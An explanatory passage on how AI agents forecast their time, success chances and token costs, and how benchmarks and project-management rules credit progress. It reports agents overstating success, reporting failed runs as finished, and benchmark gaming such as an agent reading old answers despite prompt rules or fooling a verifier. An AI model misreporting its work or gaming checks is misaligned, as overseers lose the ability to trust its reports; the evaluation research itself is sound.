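The agents forecast how long a task would take to complete, but the timer measured how long they worked before stopping. Suppose an agent predicts that the expense claim will take 30 minutes and stops after 10 without submitting it. The forecast counts as three times too high, even if finishing the claim would have taken 40 minutes.

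*AgentTime* compares forecasts with all runs and gives no separate result for successful ones. Many of the runs probably failed. In another part of the study, where agents had to work for a requested time, their average scores were between 55% and 62%.

Sol, which overestimated most, also tends to stop early. In the program-rebuilding study, it usually stopped after about half an hour and scored 82.0% on average. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%. Some of Sol's forecasts may have been reasonable for a more thorough job than the one it did.

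Early stopping is unlikely to explain everything, because more time rarely helped. The longest duration requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the agents scored higher on the longest request in only about a quarter of the tasks. Fable often did not follow the requested duration and ran only about twice as long. Astra ran about 12 times as long but scored higher on only 23% of tasks.

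Failed runs can also be unusually long. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that coding agents generally used more tokens on problems every model failed than on problems every model solved. Leaving out failed runs could therefore make the time forecasts look better or worse.

Only one set of time forecasts in these studies is known to come entirely from successful runs. Garikaparthi had GPT-5 use tools to do six jobs, including building a landing page and debugging a project. GPT-5 succeeded at all six, taking 41 to 75 seconds on each, but it had predicted 6 to 26 times as long. Early quitting can't explain these errors, but six jobs of about a minute each are weak evidence about tasks that take several hours.

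GPT-4o succeeded at only two of the same six jobs. Four of its runs lasted just over ten minutes, which suggests they hit a time limit. Its forecasts for three of those four were too short. Someone who studied mostly such runs would have concluded that agents underestimate how long they will take.

Task length also matters when comparing Fable with people, who tend to overestimate short tasks too. Fable's overestimates shrank as tasks got longer. If that trend continued, they would disappear at a little over two hours, about 11 times its typical runtime, and Fable would underestimate longer tasks. But the trend is too uncertain to rely on, because the 95% confidence interval for the switch to underestimating runs from about 45 minutes to practically never.

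The agents in *AgentTime* made each forecast in a fresh session, without a record of their earlier runs, so they could not have ignored past results the way people who commit the planning fallacy do.

Garikaparthi came closer to testing this by telling GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task. Before this feedback, its forecasts averaged 13.2 times the actual duration on five tasks. Afterward, they averaged 2.3 times the actual duration on five new tasks. The two sets of tasks differed, so the feedback may explain only part of the improvement, and individual forecasts were still off by a factor of two to four. Still, GPT-5 appears to have made some use of its record, which the students in the tutorial experiment often failed to do.

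### Estimating the chance of success

Agents are much more consistently optimistic about whether they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate session of the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages. It could read the project's files but not run the tests.

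| Average estimated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

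According to the paper's summary, some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. These figures are for Gemini, and the 77% comes from reviewing finished work, so it is closer to a false claim of completion than to a forecast. Before the work began, Gemini forecast 99%.

The models' estimates of success fell during the work, by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop is weak evidence that the models noticed when a run was going wrong. Claude's average estimate fell to 17%, ten points below its true success rate. Stopping every run with a low estimate would have ended many that were going to succeed.

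The average estimate then rose again after the work was finished, by 44 points for Claude. During a run, the judge saw the agent's steps, including confusion and failed attempts, but afterwards it saw only the task, the finished patch and the changed code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would have to know an exact setting name. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

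Estimates can be too high on average and still rank tasks correctly. Researchers measure this ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Estimates made before the work scored 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, while those made afterwards scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 respectively. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the solution improved the ranking.

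Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. GPT lowered its estimates equally for good and bad patches, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have had the same effect. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for patches that failed, which is an improvement if it holds up in a larger sample.

### Confidence along a run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard research questions by searching the web and report their confidence with every action, instead of at a few points. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through a run and 65% by the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

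The final estimates were still useful for telling successful runs from failed ones, with an average AUROC of 0.85. The average was only about 0.60 halfway through the runs and still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps. If a user had flagged every run with a confidence below 90% at the halfway point, 64% of the flagged runs would have failed, barely above the 62% failure rate for all runs.

The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, because confidence in an abandoned line is a weak predictor of the agent's final answer. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence became steadily more informative after the last change.

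A search agent can drop a bad idea without consequences, but a coding agent has usually changed files by the time it recognizes one. If this explanation is right, confidence halfway through a task should be more informative in coding than in search. Results from a set of command-line tasks support this, with three of the models reaching AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. But Kaddour and colleagues found only 0.51 to 0.64 at the same point in their programming tasks. The two studies used different models and tasks, and one took its estimates from the working agent while the other used a separate session, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

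Not every model is overconfident about its results. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's program-rebuilding study, agents estimated what percentage they would score on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that came in below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. On the hardest program, Sol and Opus 5 could both tell that the work had gone badly but still estimated about 70%. Their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

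### Too few tokens

Users usually pay for an agent's work by the token, and agents underestimate how many tokens they will use. Bai and colleagues had eight models forecast their own token use on 500 programming problems. Before each forecast, the model could inspect the project and run preliminary commands. All eight predicted too few tokens overall. The highest correlation between forecasts and actual use was 0.39.

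The error was largest for input tokens, the text that the model reads. Because the agent resends its whole history at every call, total input grows much faster than the history itself. If the first call reads L tokens, each later call adds g tokens to the history, and there are n calls, then

total input = nL + g × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per call, and rereads the whole history each time. After 50 calls, the history contains about 110,000 tokens, but the model has read 2.95 million. After 100 calls, it has read 10.9 million. An agent that expects 50 calls but needs 100 will therefore underestimate its input by a factor of nearly four. Even with discounts for repeated text, rereading was the largest expense for the one model whose costs Bai and colleagues analyzed in detail.

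The same run can take fewer minutes and more tokens than its agent predicted. Suppose an agent expects the expense claim to take 150 steps of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes. If it takes 400 steps of 4 seconds each, it will finish in about 27 minutes. The agent's time forecast is almost double the actual time, even though it expected far too few steps. Whether this explains the two studies' results is unknown, because neither had agents forecast both time and tokens for the same run.

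Some of the error in token forecasts is unavoidable. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and some runs differed by a factor of 30. Human judgments of difficulty are only a rough guide to token use. About 7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

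Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting a task's cost as on doing the task, while GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task.

### A new range at every turn

A forecast made at the start can't account for what happens later, so *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for a new forecast after every turn. The agent had to give a lower and an upper limit for the budget it still needed, or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget.

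The researchers first recorded a complete run. They then showed the agent the record up to each turn, with the amount used so far, and asked for a forecast. Asking during the run itself would have added the cost of forecasting to the cost being forecast. For runs that succeeded, they scored each range as

score = 1 − (upper limit − lower limit) / actual remainder

with a score of zero if the remainder fell outside the range, if the range was wider than the remainder, or if the agent had declared the task impossible. When 100 steps remain, a range of 80 to 120 scores 0.6 and a range of 40 to 90 scores nothing. This prevents an agent from doing well by giving ranges so wide that they can't be wrong.

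Five models forecast their remaining costs in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web searches, programming problems and a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. The weaker models tended to be the most optimistic. In successful programming runs, the actual remaining cost fell within GPT-5.2 Instant's forecast range 44% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7's 30% and Qwen3-235B's 6.5%. Opus solved the most problems, so being good at a task did not guarantee accurate forecasts of its cost.

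The count of low and high misses seems to include failed runs, which often continue until they reach a limit. These runs can make a forecast look too low, just as stopping early can make a time forecast look too high. The percentages for the programming runs avoid this problem because they include only successful runs.

The agents were slow to warn of failure. In runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most warnings came in the last fifth of the run. This resembles the human projects whose reports matched the plan until the money was almost gone, although the agents had a running total of their spending.

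Although the warnings came late, stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were close to zero for the web searches, where most models took only two to four turns.

### What training changed

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts for the box-pushing puzzle. They first showed it examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward more accurate forecasts.

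| | Before training | After examples | After examples and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether it could finish | 25.5% | About 90% | – |
| Remainder within the predicted range | 10.5% | 26% to 53% | 47% |

The model learned quickly to judge whether a task was feasible, so Lin and colleagues conclude that it already had most of this ability and needed to learn how to express it. Predicting the remaining amount was harder. After training on examples, the result depended on how wide the ranges in those examples were, and very wide ranges captured over 90% of the remaining amounts but were too vague to be useful. Training with rewards but no examples failed completely, as the model either called every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format.

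In additional experiments by Lin and colleagues, training the same model on the other settings raised the figure to 57% for web searches and 79% for warehouse costs, both above the 47% they present as the limit of what training achieved. On programming problems, the setting most like the long tasks agents now do, the figure stayed at 0%, and only about half of the trained model's answers were in the right format.

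The skill also transferred poorly. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept 17% to 36% of their score. A company that wanted reliable forecasts would probably have to train models separately for each kind of work.

### Forecasts from past runs

A company can also use records of past runs to forecast without asking the agent, an approach called the outside view. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on 11,712 runs by six models. Its program learns from completed runs how many calls to expect and how quickly the history grows, then updates its forecast after each call.

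Before the work began, the records gave little advantage. On programming problems with GPT-5.4, the program's forecasts of total token use were off by an average of 144,000, and the agent's own by 152,000. Across all models and tasks, the program did slightly worse at the start than the best competing method. It did much better once a run was under way, when its average error in forecasting GPT-5.4's remaining tokens was 80,000, compared with 126,000 for the agent.

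Ouyang and colleagues also compared the agents' forecasts with a simple baseline that always predicts the median of past runs. In the four combinations of model and task they report in detail, the agents' errors were only 6% to 18% smaller than the baseline's, averaged over forecasts for single calls and whole tasks. Inspecting the task and following the work therefore made the agents' forecasts only a little more accurate than the median.

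The agents were also too sure of their estimates. At the start of a task, they were asked for a range that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time, but their ranges contained it 52.7% of the time. The program's ranges contained it 82.0% of the time, which is also short of 90% but makes them a much safer basis for setting a budget.

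## Rules for reporting progress

Progress reports and forecasts are often wrong, whether they come from agents or people. Project managers have long dealt with this by limiting what counts as progress. They give credit for an observable event, such as a customer accepting a piece of work, and ignore how close to finished the work feels to the person doing it.

### When to give credit

*Best Practice 9*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) guidance on schedules, lists the common rules for crediting progress. Under 0/100, a part of the project gets no credit until it is finished. Under 50/50, it gets half its credit when work on it starts and the rest when work ends. Weighted milestones give each step within a part a fixed share of the credit. Managers can also ask for a percentage complete, which GAO says should be based on something countable, such as finished drawings.

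All of these rules need a definition of "finished". *Measuring progress in software development* (Kiewel, 1998) describes a project whose developers divided their work into packages, usually of 40 to 100 hours. Each package had a written criterion that began "The work package is complete when …".

Suppose a team is building an expense-claim system in ten parts, each budgeted at ten days of work. The developers consider six parts finished. They have designed and built two more and only designed the last two. They guess that these four are three quarters done on average. For each part, design counts for 20% of progress, building for 40% and acceptance for 40%. Under a written definition, a part is finished when it passes its tests and the accounts department accepts it. Two of the six parts the developers consider finished fail their tests.

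| Rule | If the developers decide what is finished | If the written definition decides |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own estimate | 90% | – |
| 50/50 | 80% | 70% |
| Weighted milestones | 76% | 68% |
| 0/100 | 60% | 40% |

Depending on the rule, the same project on the same day can be reported as anywhere from 40% to 90% complete. Under the 50/50 rule, the team could have reported 50% on the first morning by starting all ten parts at once. The 0/100 rule gives no credit for starting a part, but it ignores work already done on unfinished parts, so it works best when parts are short. *Summary Of Measures Of Earned Value*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, recommends 0/100 for short parts and weighted milestones for longer ones with unequal steps.

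According to the consulting firm Humphreys & Associates, most projects capped estimated progress on a package at 90% (or a similar figure) until it was completely finished, but this "did little to mitigate the problem". A package that is 60% complete can still be reported at 90%. The cap could create a plateau at 90% even when estimates are accurate, since a package that is 95% complete has to be reported at 90% until it is finished.

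Kiewel's team calculated percent complete as the hours spent divided by the sum of those hours and the hours the developer still expected to need. A developer who has spent 90 hours and expects to need ten more is at 90%. If the project stalls, the developer might have spent 120 hours a week later and still expect to need ten more, which puts the figure at 92%. Kiewel therefore also tracked the weekly change in the estimated total hours, an increase of 30 in this example. The company's executives admired the method until it showed that their release dates were unrealistic. They then stopped asking for work packages and told the developers to begin.

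### Earned value

Earned value is the budgeted cost of the work that has earned credit so far. Managers compare it with what the project has actually spent:

cost performance index = earned value / actual cost

estimate at completion = actual cost + (total budget − earned value) / index

An index of 0.8 means each dollar spent has produced 80 cents' worth of budgeted work. The second formula assumes the rest of the work will go as efficiently as the work so far, and it simplifies to the total budget divided by the index.

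If the team building the expense system has spent 80 of its 100 budgeted days, the crediting rules lead to very different forecasts.

| Rule | Earned value | Index | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own estimate | 90 days | 1.13 | 89 days |
| 50/50, written definition | 70 days | 0.88 | 114 days |
| Weighted milestones, written definition | 68 days | 0.85 | 118 days |
| 0/100, written definition | 40 days | 0.50 | 200 days |

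By the developers' own estimate, the project needs nine more days and will finish under budget, but by weighted milestones it needs 38 more. The 0/100 forecast is almost certainly too high, because the 80 days spent so far include work on six parts that have received no credit yet.

Managers can also use the index to check a promise to stay within budget. To keep that promise, the team would have to do the remaining 32 days' worth of work (by the milestone rule) in 20 days. That requires an efficiency of 1.6, and so far the team has managed 0.85. *Cost Performance Index Stability* (Christensen and Heise, 1993) gives a real example, the US Navy's canceled A-12 stealth bomber. At 48% complete, the program's index was 0.76, and it needed 1.22 for the rest of the work, so the contractor would have had to become 60% more efficient.

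### How early the index settles

Christensen and Heise examined 155 defense contracts from 44 programs. They called a contract's index stable from a given point if its highest and lowest values from then until the end of the contract differed by less than 0.2. The index was stable from 20% complete on 134 contracts (86%) and from 50% complete on 153. It usually got worse over time, so they recommend treating a forecast based on it as a minimum for the final cost.

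The "stability rule", as this finding became known, is weaker than it sounds. An index that falls from 0.95 to 0.80 counts as stable, although the forecast for a $100 million contract rises from $105 million to $125 million. Christensen and Heise also point out that much of the stability comes from calculating the index over all the work since the start. If the first 50 days' worth of work takes 50 days and the next ten days' worth takes 15, the index falls only from 1.00 to 0.92. When they calculated it for three months at a time, it was stable in only 10 of the 155 contracts, even in the second half.

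Petter, Ritschel and White (2015) tested different definitions on 209 newer contracts in *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts*. Under the 1993 definition, 83% were stable from the point when they were 20% complete. But when the index had to stay within 0.10 of its final value, only 56% were stable from that point, and the share did not reach 80% until the contracts were 55% complete. Like earlier researchers, they left out contracts whose budgets had been reset. Such contracts are often in serious trouble, so the index is probably less reliable for defense contracts as a whole than these figures suggest.

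The rule did worse in other studies. Petter and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Henderson and Zwikael of 45 technology and construction projects in Britain, Israel and Australia, where the index often settled only after 80% completion. *Cost performance index stability* (Clayson, Thal and White, 2018) found that the index for environmental cleanup projects settled 41% of the way through their duration. Even within defense, *Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) found that cost forecasts came within 10% of the final figure only at about 70% completion. These studies measured stability in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but none supports relying on the index at 20% completion for every kind of project.

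GAO's *Project Future Performance* still repeats the 20% rule. It also recommends calculating several forecasts and presenting them as a range, with the forecast based on the overall index as the best case.

Calculating such an index for an agent would require a budget for each checkpoint and verified scores during the run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* provides these scores every half hour, but not the budgets. Until researchers test the index on agents, there is no reason to expect it to stabilize at any particular point in a run.

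### Completion beside partial credit

The crediting rules are easier to apply to agents. A completion rate applies the 0/100 rule to a whole task, and a partial score applies the weighted-milestone rule. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 106 office-software tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each completed four tasks (3.8%), but their partial scores were 43.9% and 37.0%.

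The completion rate keeps readers from mistaking satisfied checks for finished work. However, it hides the difference between two models that complete the same number of tasks but satisfy different numbers of checks, which is the usual objection to all-or-nothing scoring. The objection is sound when a benchmark publishes only the completion rate, and it applies most to long tasks. Similarly, the 0/100 rule in project management, which gives no credit for a work package until it is finished, suits only short packages. Publishing the share of checks satisfied alongside the completion rate answers the objection, and the grader already has the data.

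Weighting each part of a task by effort would bring the partial score closer to the share of work done, but the score would no longer reflect how much each part matters. In an expense claim, for example, pressing the submit button takes almost no effort but matters most.

Effort weights can also be little more than guesses, especially if designers base them on human working time. In *OSWorld 2.0*, only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also easy for agents, and 44% were hard for them. A person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. Human working time is a poor guide to how much work an agent has left, though it still helps buyers estimate how much labor the agent could save.

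Designers could measure the agents' own effort instead. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) records the fewest output tokens used in any honest successful run on each of 346 command-line tasks. The median was 24,829 for tasks classed as probably hard and 12,388 for those classed as manageable. Designers could weight checkpoints the same way, but they would still have to guess the weights for checkpoints that no agent has satisfied. They can also publish the score with equal weights, so that readers can see how much the guesses matter and whether any two agents change places.

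### Where the scores lie and why runs fail

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (with single actions) both had average partial scores of about 49% in *OSWorld 2.0* and completed about 13% to 14% of the tasks. But Opus scored zero on 31% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 19%, so on tasks where they earned some credit but did not finish, Opus averaged about 64% and GPT-5.5 about 54%.

Publishing the full distribution of scores prevents readers from assuming that a typical run gets about halfway. But it makes ranking harder, because two distributions can differ in several ways. It also doesn't show how much work the unfinished runs had left.

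*DetourBench* (2026) measures the remaining work by calculating the smallest number of further actions that would complete the task. Few realistic tasks are simple enough for this calculation. Six runs failed at a task whose shortest solution takes 20 actions. Two stopped one action short, three ran out of budget 85% to 95% of the way through, and one made an irreversible mistake. A completion rate counts all six as zero. No percentage would make sense for the run with the irreversible mistake, because no further actions could have finished the task.

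Breaking failures down by stage keeps readers from assuming that agents mostly fail at the end. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest decisive error in each of 122 genuine failures. They attributed 39% of these failures to errors in checking and responding to feedback, 35% to planning and 14% to carrying out actions. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

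Such a breakdown leaves out any errors that came later in the same run. It also depends on judgment, and the two AI models that labeled the failures agreed only moderately on the categories. If the stages follow one another, readers need to know how many runs reached each stage to calculate its hazard rate.

### Repeated runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of coding tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run of each task they counted, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to chance.

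A steady average can hide unreliable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one agent five times, and the agent's overall quality score barely changed (standard deviation 0.94 points out of 100). But the agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only some of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into the same three groups.

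Before checking whether an agent's results are consistent, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) excludes runs that failed because the test machine crashed or the account ran out of credit. The main drawback of running each task several times to check consistency is that the same budget covers fewer tasks, since five runs of 100 tasks cost about as much as one run of 500 different tasks.

### The cost of a finished task

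Dividing the total cost by the number of finished tasks shows how much failed attempts add to the cost of each finished task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 with batched actions cost about $72 per task attempted, or $351 per task finished. MiniMax M3 finished only five of the 108 tasks but looks like the better buy, at $2.40 per attempt and $52 per finished task. Cost per finished task doesn't reflect how difficult the finished tasks were or how many remain undone.

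*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) calculates token use from successful runs only and reports token use in failed runs separately, because a failed run delivers nothing. In its tests, the median successful run used 81,510 input tokens and the median failed run used 181,806. If half of an agent's runs failed and these figures were typical, each success would take about 263,000 input tokens including the failed run, so someone planning a budget would need that figure rather than 81,510.

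*Efficient Agents* (2025) estimates the cost of a success by dividing the cost of one attempt by the success rate. This works for retries only if each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) uses recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks to calculate what retries would have cost.

| | One attempt | Up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 59.7% | 70.0% |
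| Cost per completed task | $0.70 | $1.32 |

The last completions cost much more than the average, at about $10 for each task added by the fourth attempt. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the others. After one attempt at each, nine tenths of the unfinished tasks are hard ones, so second attempts are much less likely to succeed than first attempts. The last completions in a benchmark can therefore be very expensive even if no single task gets harder toward its end.

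### Verifiers and gaming

All of these figures depend on the check that decides whether a task is finished. If a verifier does the check, an agent can't raise its score by overclaiming. But a pass or fail verdict leaves out the agent's explanation of what it did, and verifiers make mistakes. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 23 wrong verdicts (15.3%). In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. They did not review passes, so their results don't show how often verifiers accept faulty work. Benchmark developers should have people recheck a sample of both passes and failures.

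Anyone who knows a rule can try to exploit it. A team under the 50/50 rule can start every task at once, and a developer can lower an agent's cost per finished task by having it give up quickly on hard ones. *OSWorld 2.0* reports a search for such loopholes in its own grading. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops, a driving route could pass.

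Hidden tests and technical restrictions help. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) enforces its important rules in the tools, because instructions in the prompt had not stopped an agent from reading old answers. Publishing several measures together also exposes some tricks. For example, giving up on hard tasks lowers the cost per finished task, but it usually lowers the partial score too. Extra measures don't help against an agent that fools the verifier, since one false pass improves nearly every figure, so protecting and rechecking the verifier matters more than adding another measure.

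### A model results table

Suppose a benchmark runs agents A and B four times on each of 50 tasks, for 200 runs per agent. Both have the same average partial score, but A completes the task in twice as many runs as B. If the benchmark relied on the agents' own reports, and the agents reported success on every run that succeeded, B would appear to complete the task in 66% of its runs and A in 48%.

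Each row below would be a column in the published table.

| Published figure | A | B | What a reader could infer | What a reader could not infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 30% | 15% | A satisfies every requirement twice as often | How far the other runs got |
| Average partial score, equal weights | 60% | 60% | Both satisfy the same share of checks | The share of the work done, or the chance of finishing |
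| Average partial score, effort weights | 52% | 41% | More of B's credit comes from easy checks | Whether the missing checks are important |
| Runs scoring 0 / 1–89% / 90–99% / 100% | 40 / 80 / 20 / 60 | 30 / 80 / 60 / 30 | Of the runs that reach 90%, a quarter of A's and two thirds of B's don't finish | How many steps those runs had left |
| Failures while gathering information / doing the work / checking it | 50 / 65 / 25 | 40 / 55 / 75 | B's developers should look at checking first | Whether the same runs would have failed later for another reason |
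| Tasks finished in all four runs / some / none | 10 / 12 / 28 | 2 / 16 / 32 | A is more dependable on these tasks | How either agent would do on other kinds of task |
| Cost per finished run, including failures | $40 | $33 | B's successes are cheaper on average | What additional successes would cost |
| Failed runs that the agent reported as finished | 25% | 60% | Someone has to check B's work when it reports success | Whether B misjudged its work or misreported it |
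| Wrong verdicts among 30 passes / 30 failures that people rechecked | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | Verifier errors probably don't explain A's lead | Whether the work meets needs that the task didn't state |
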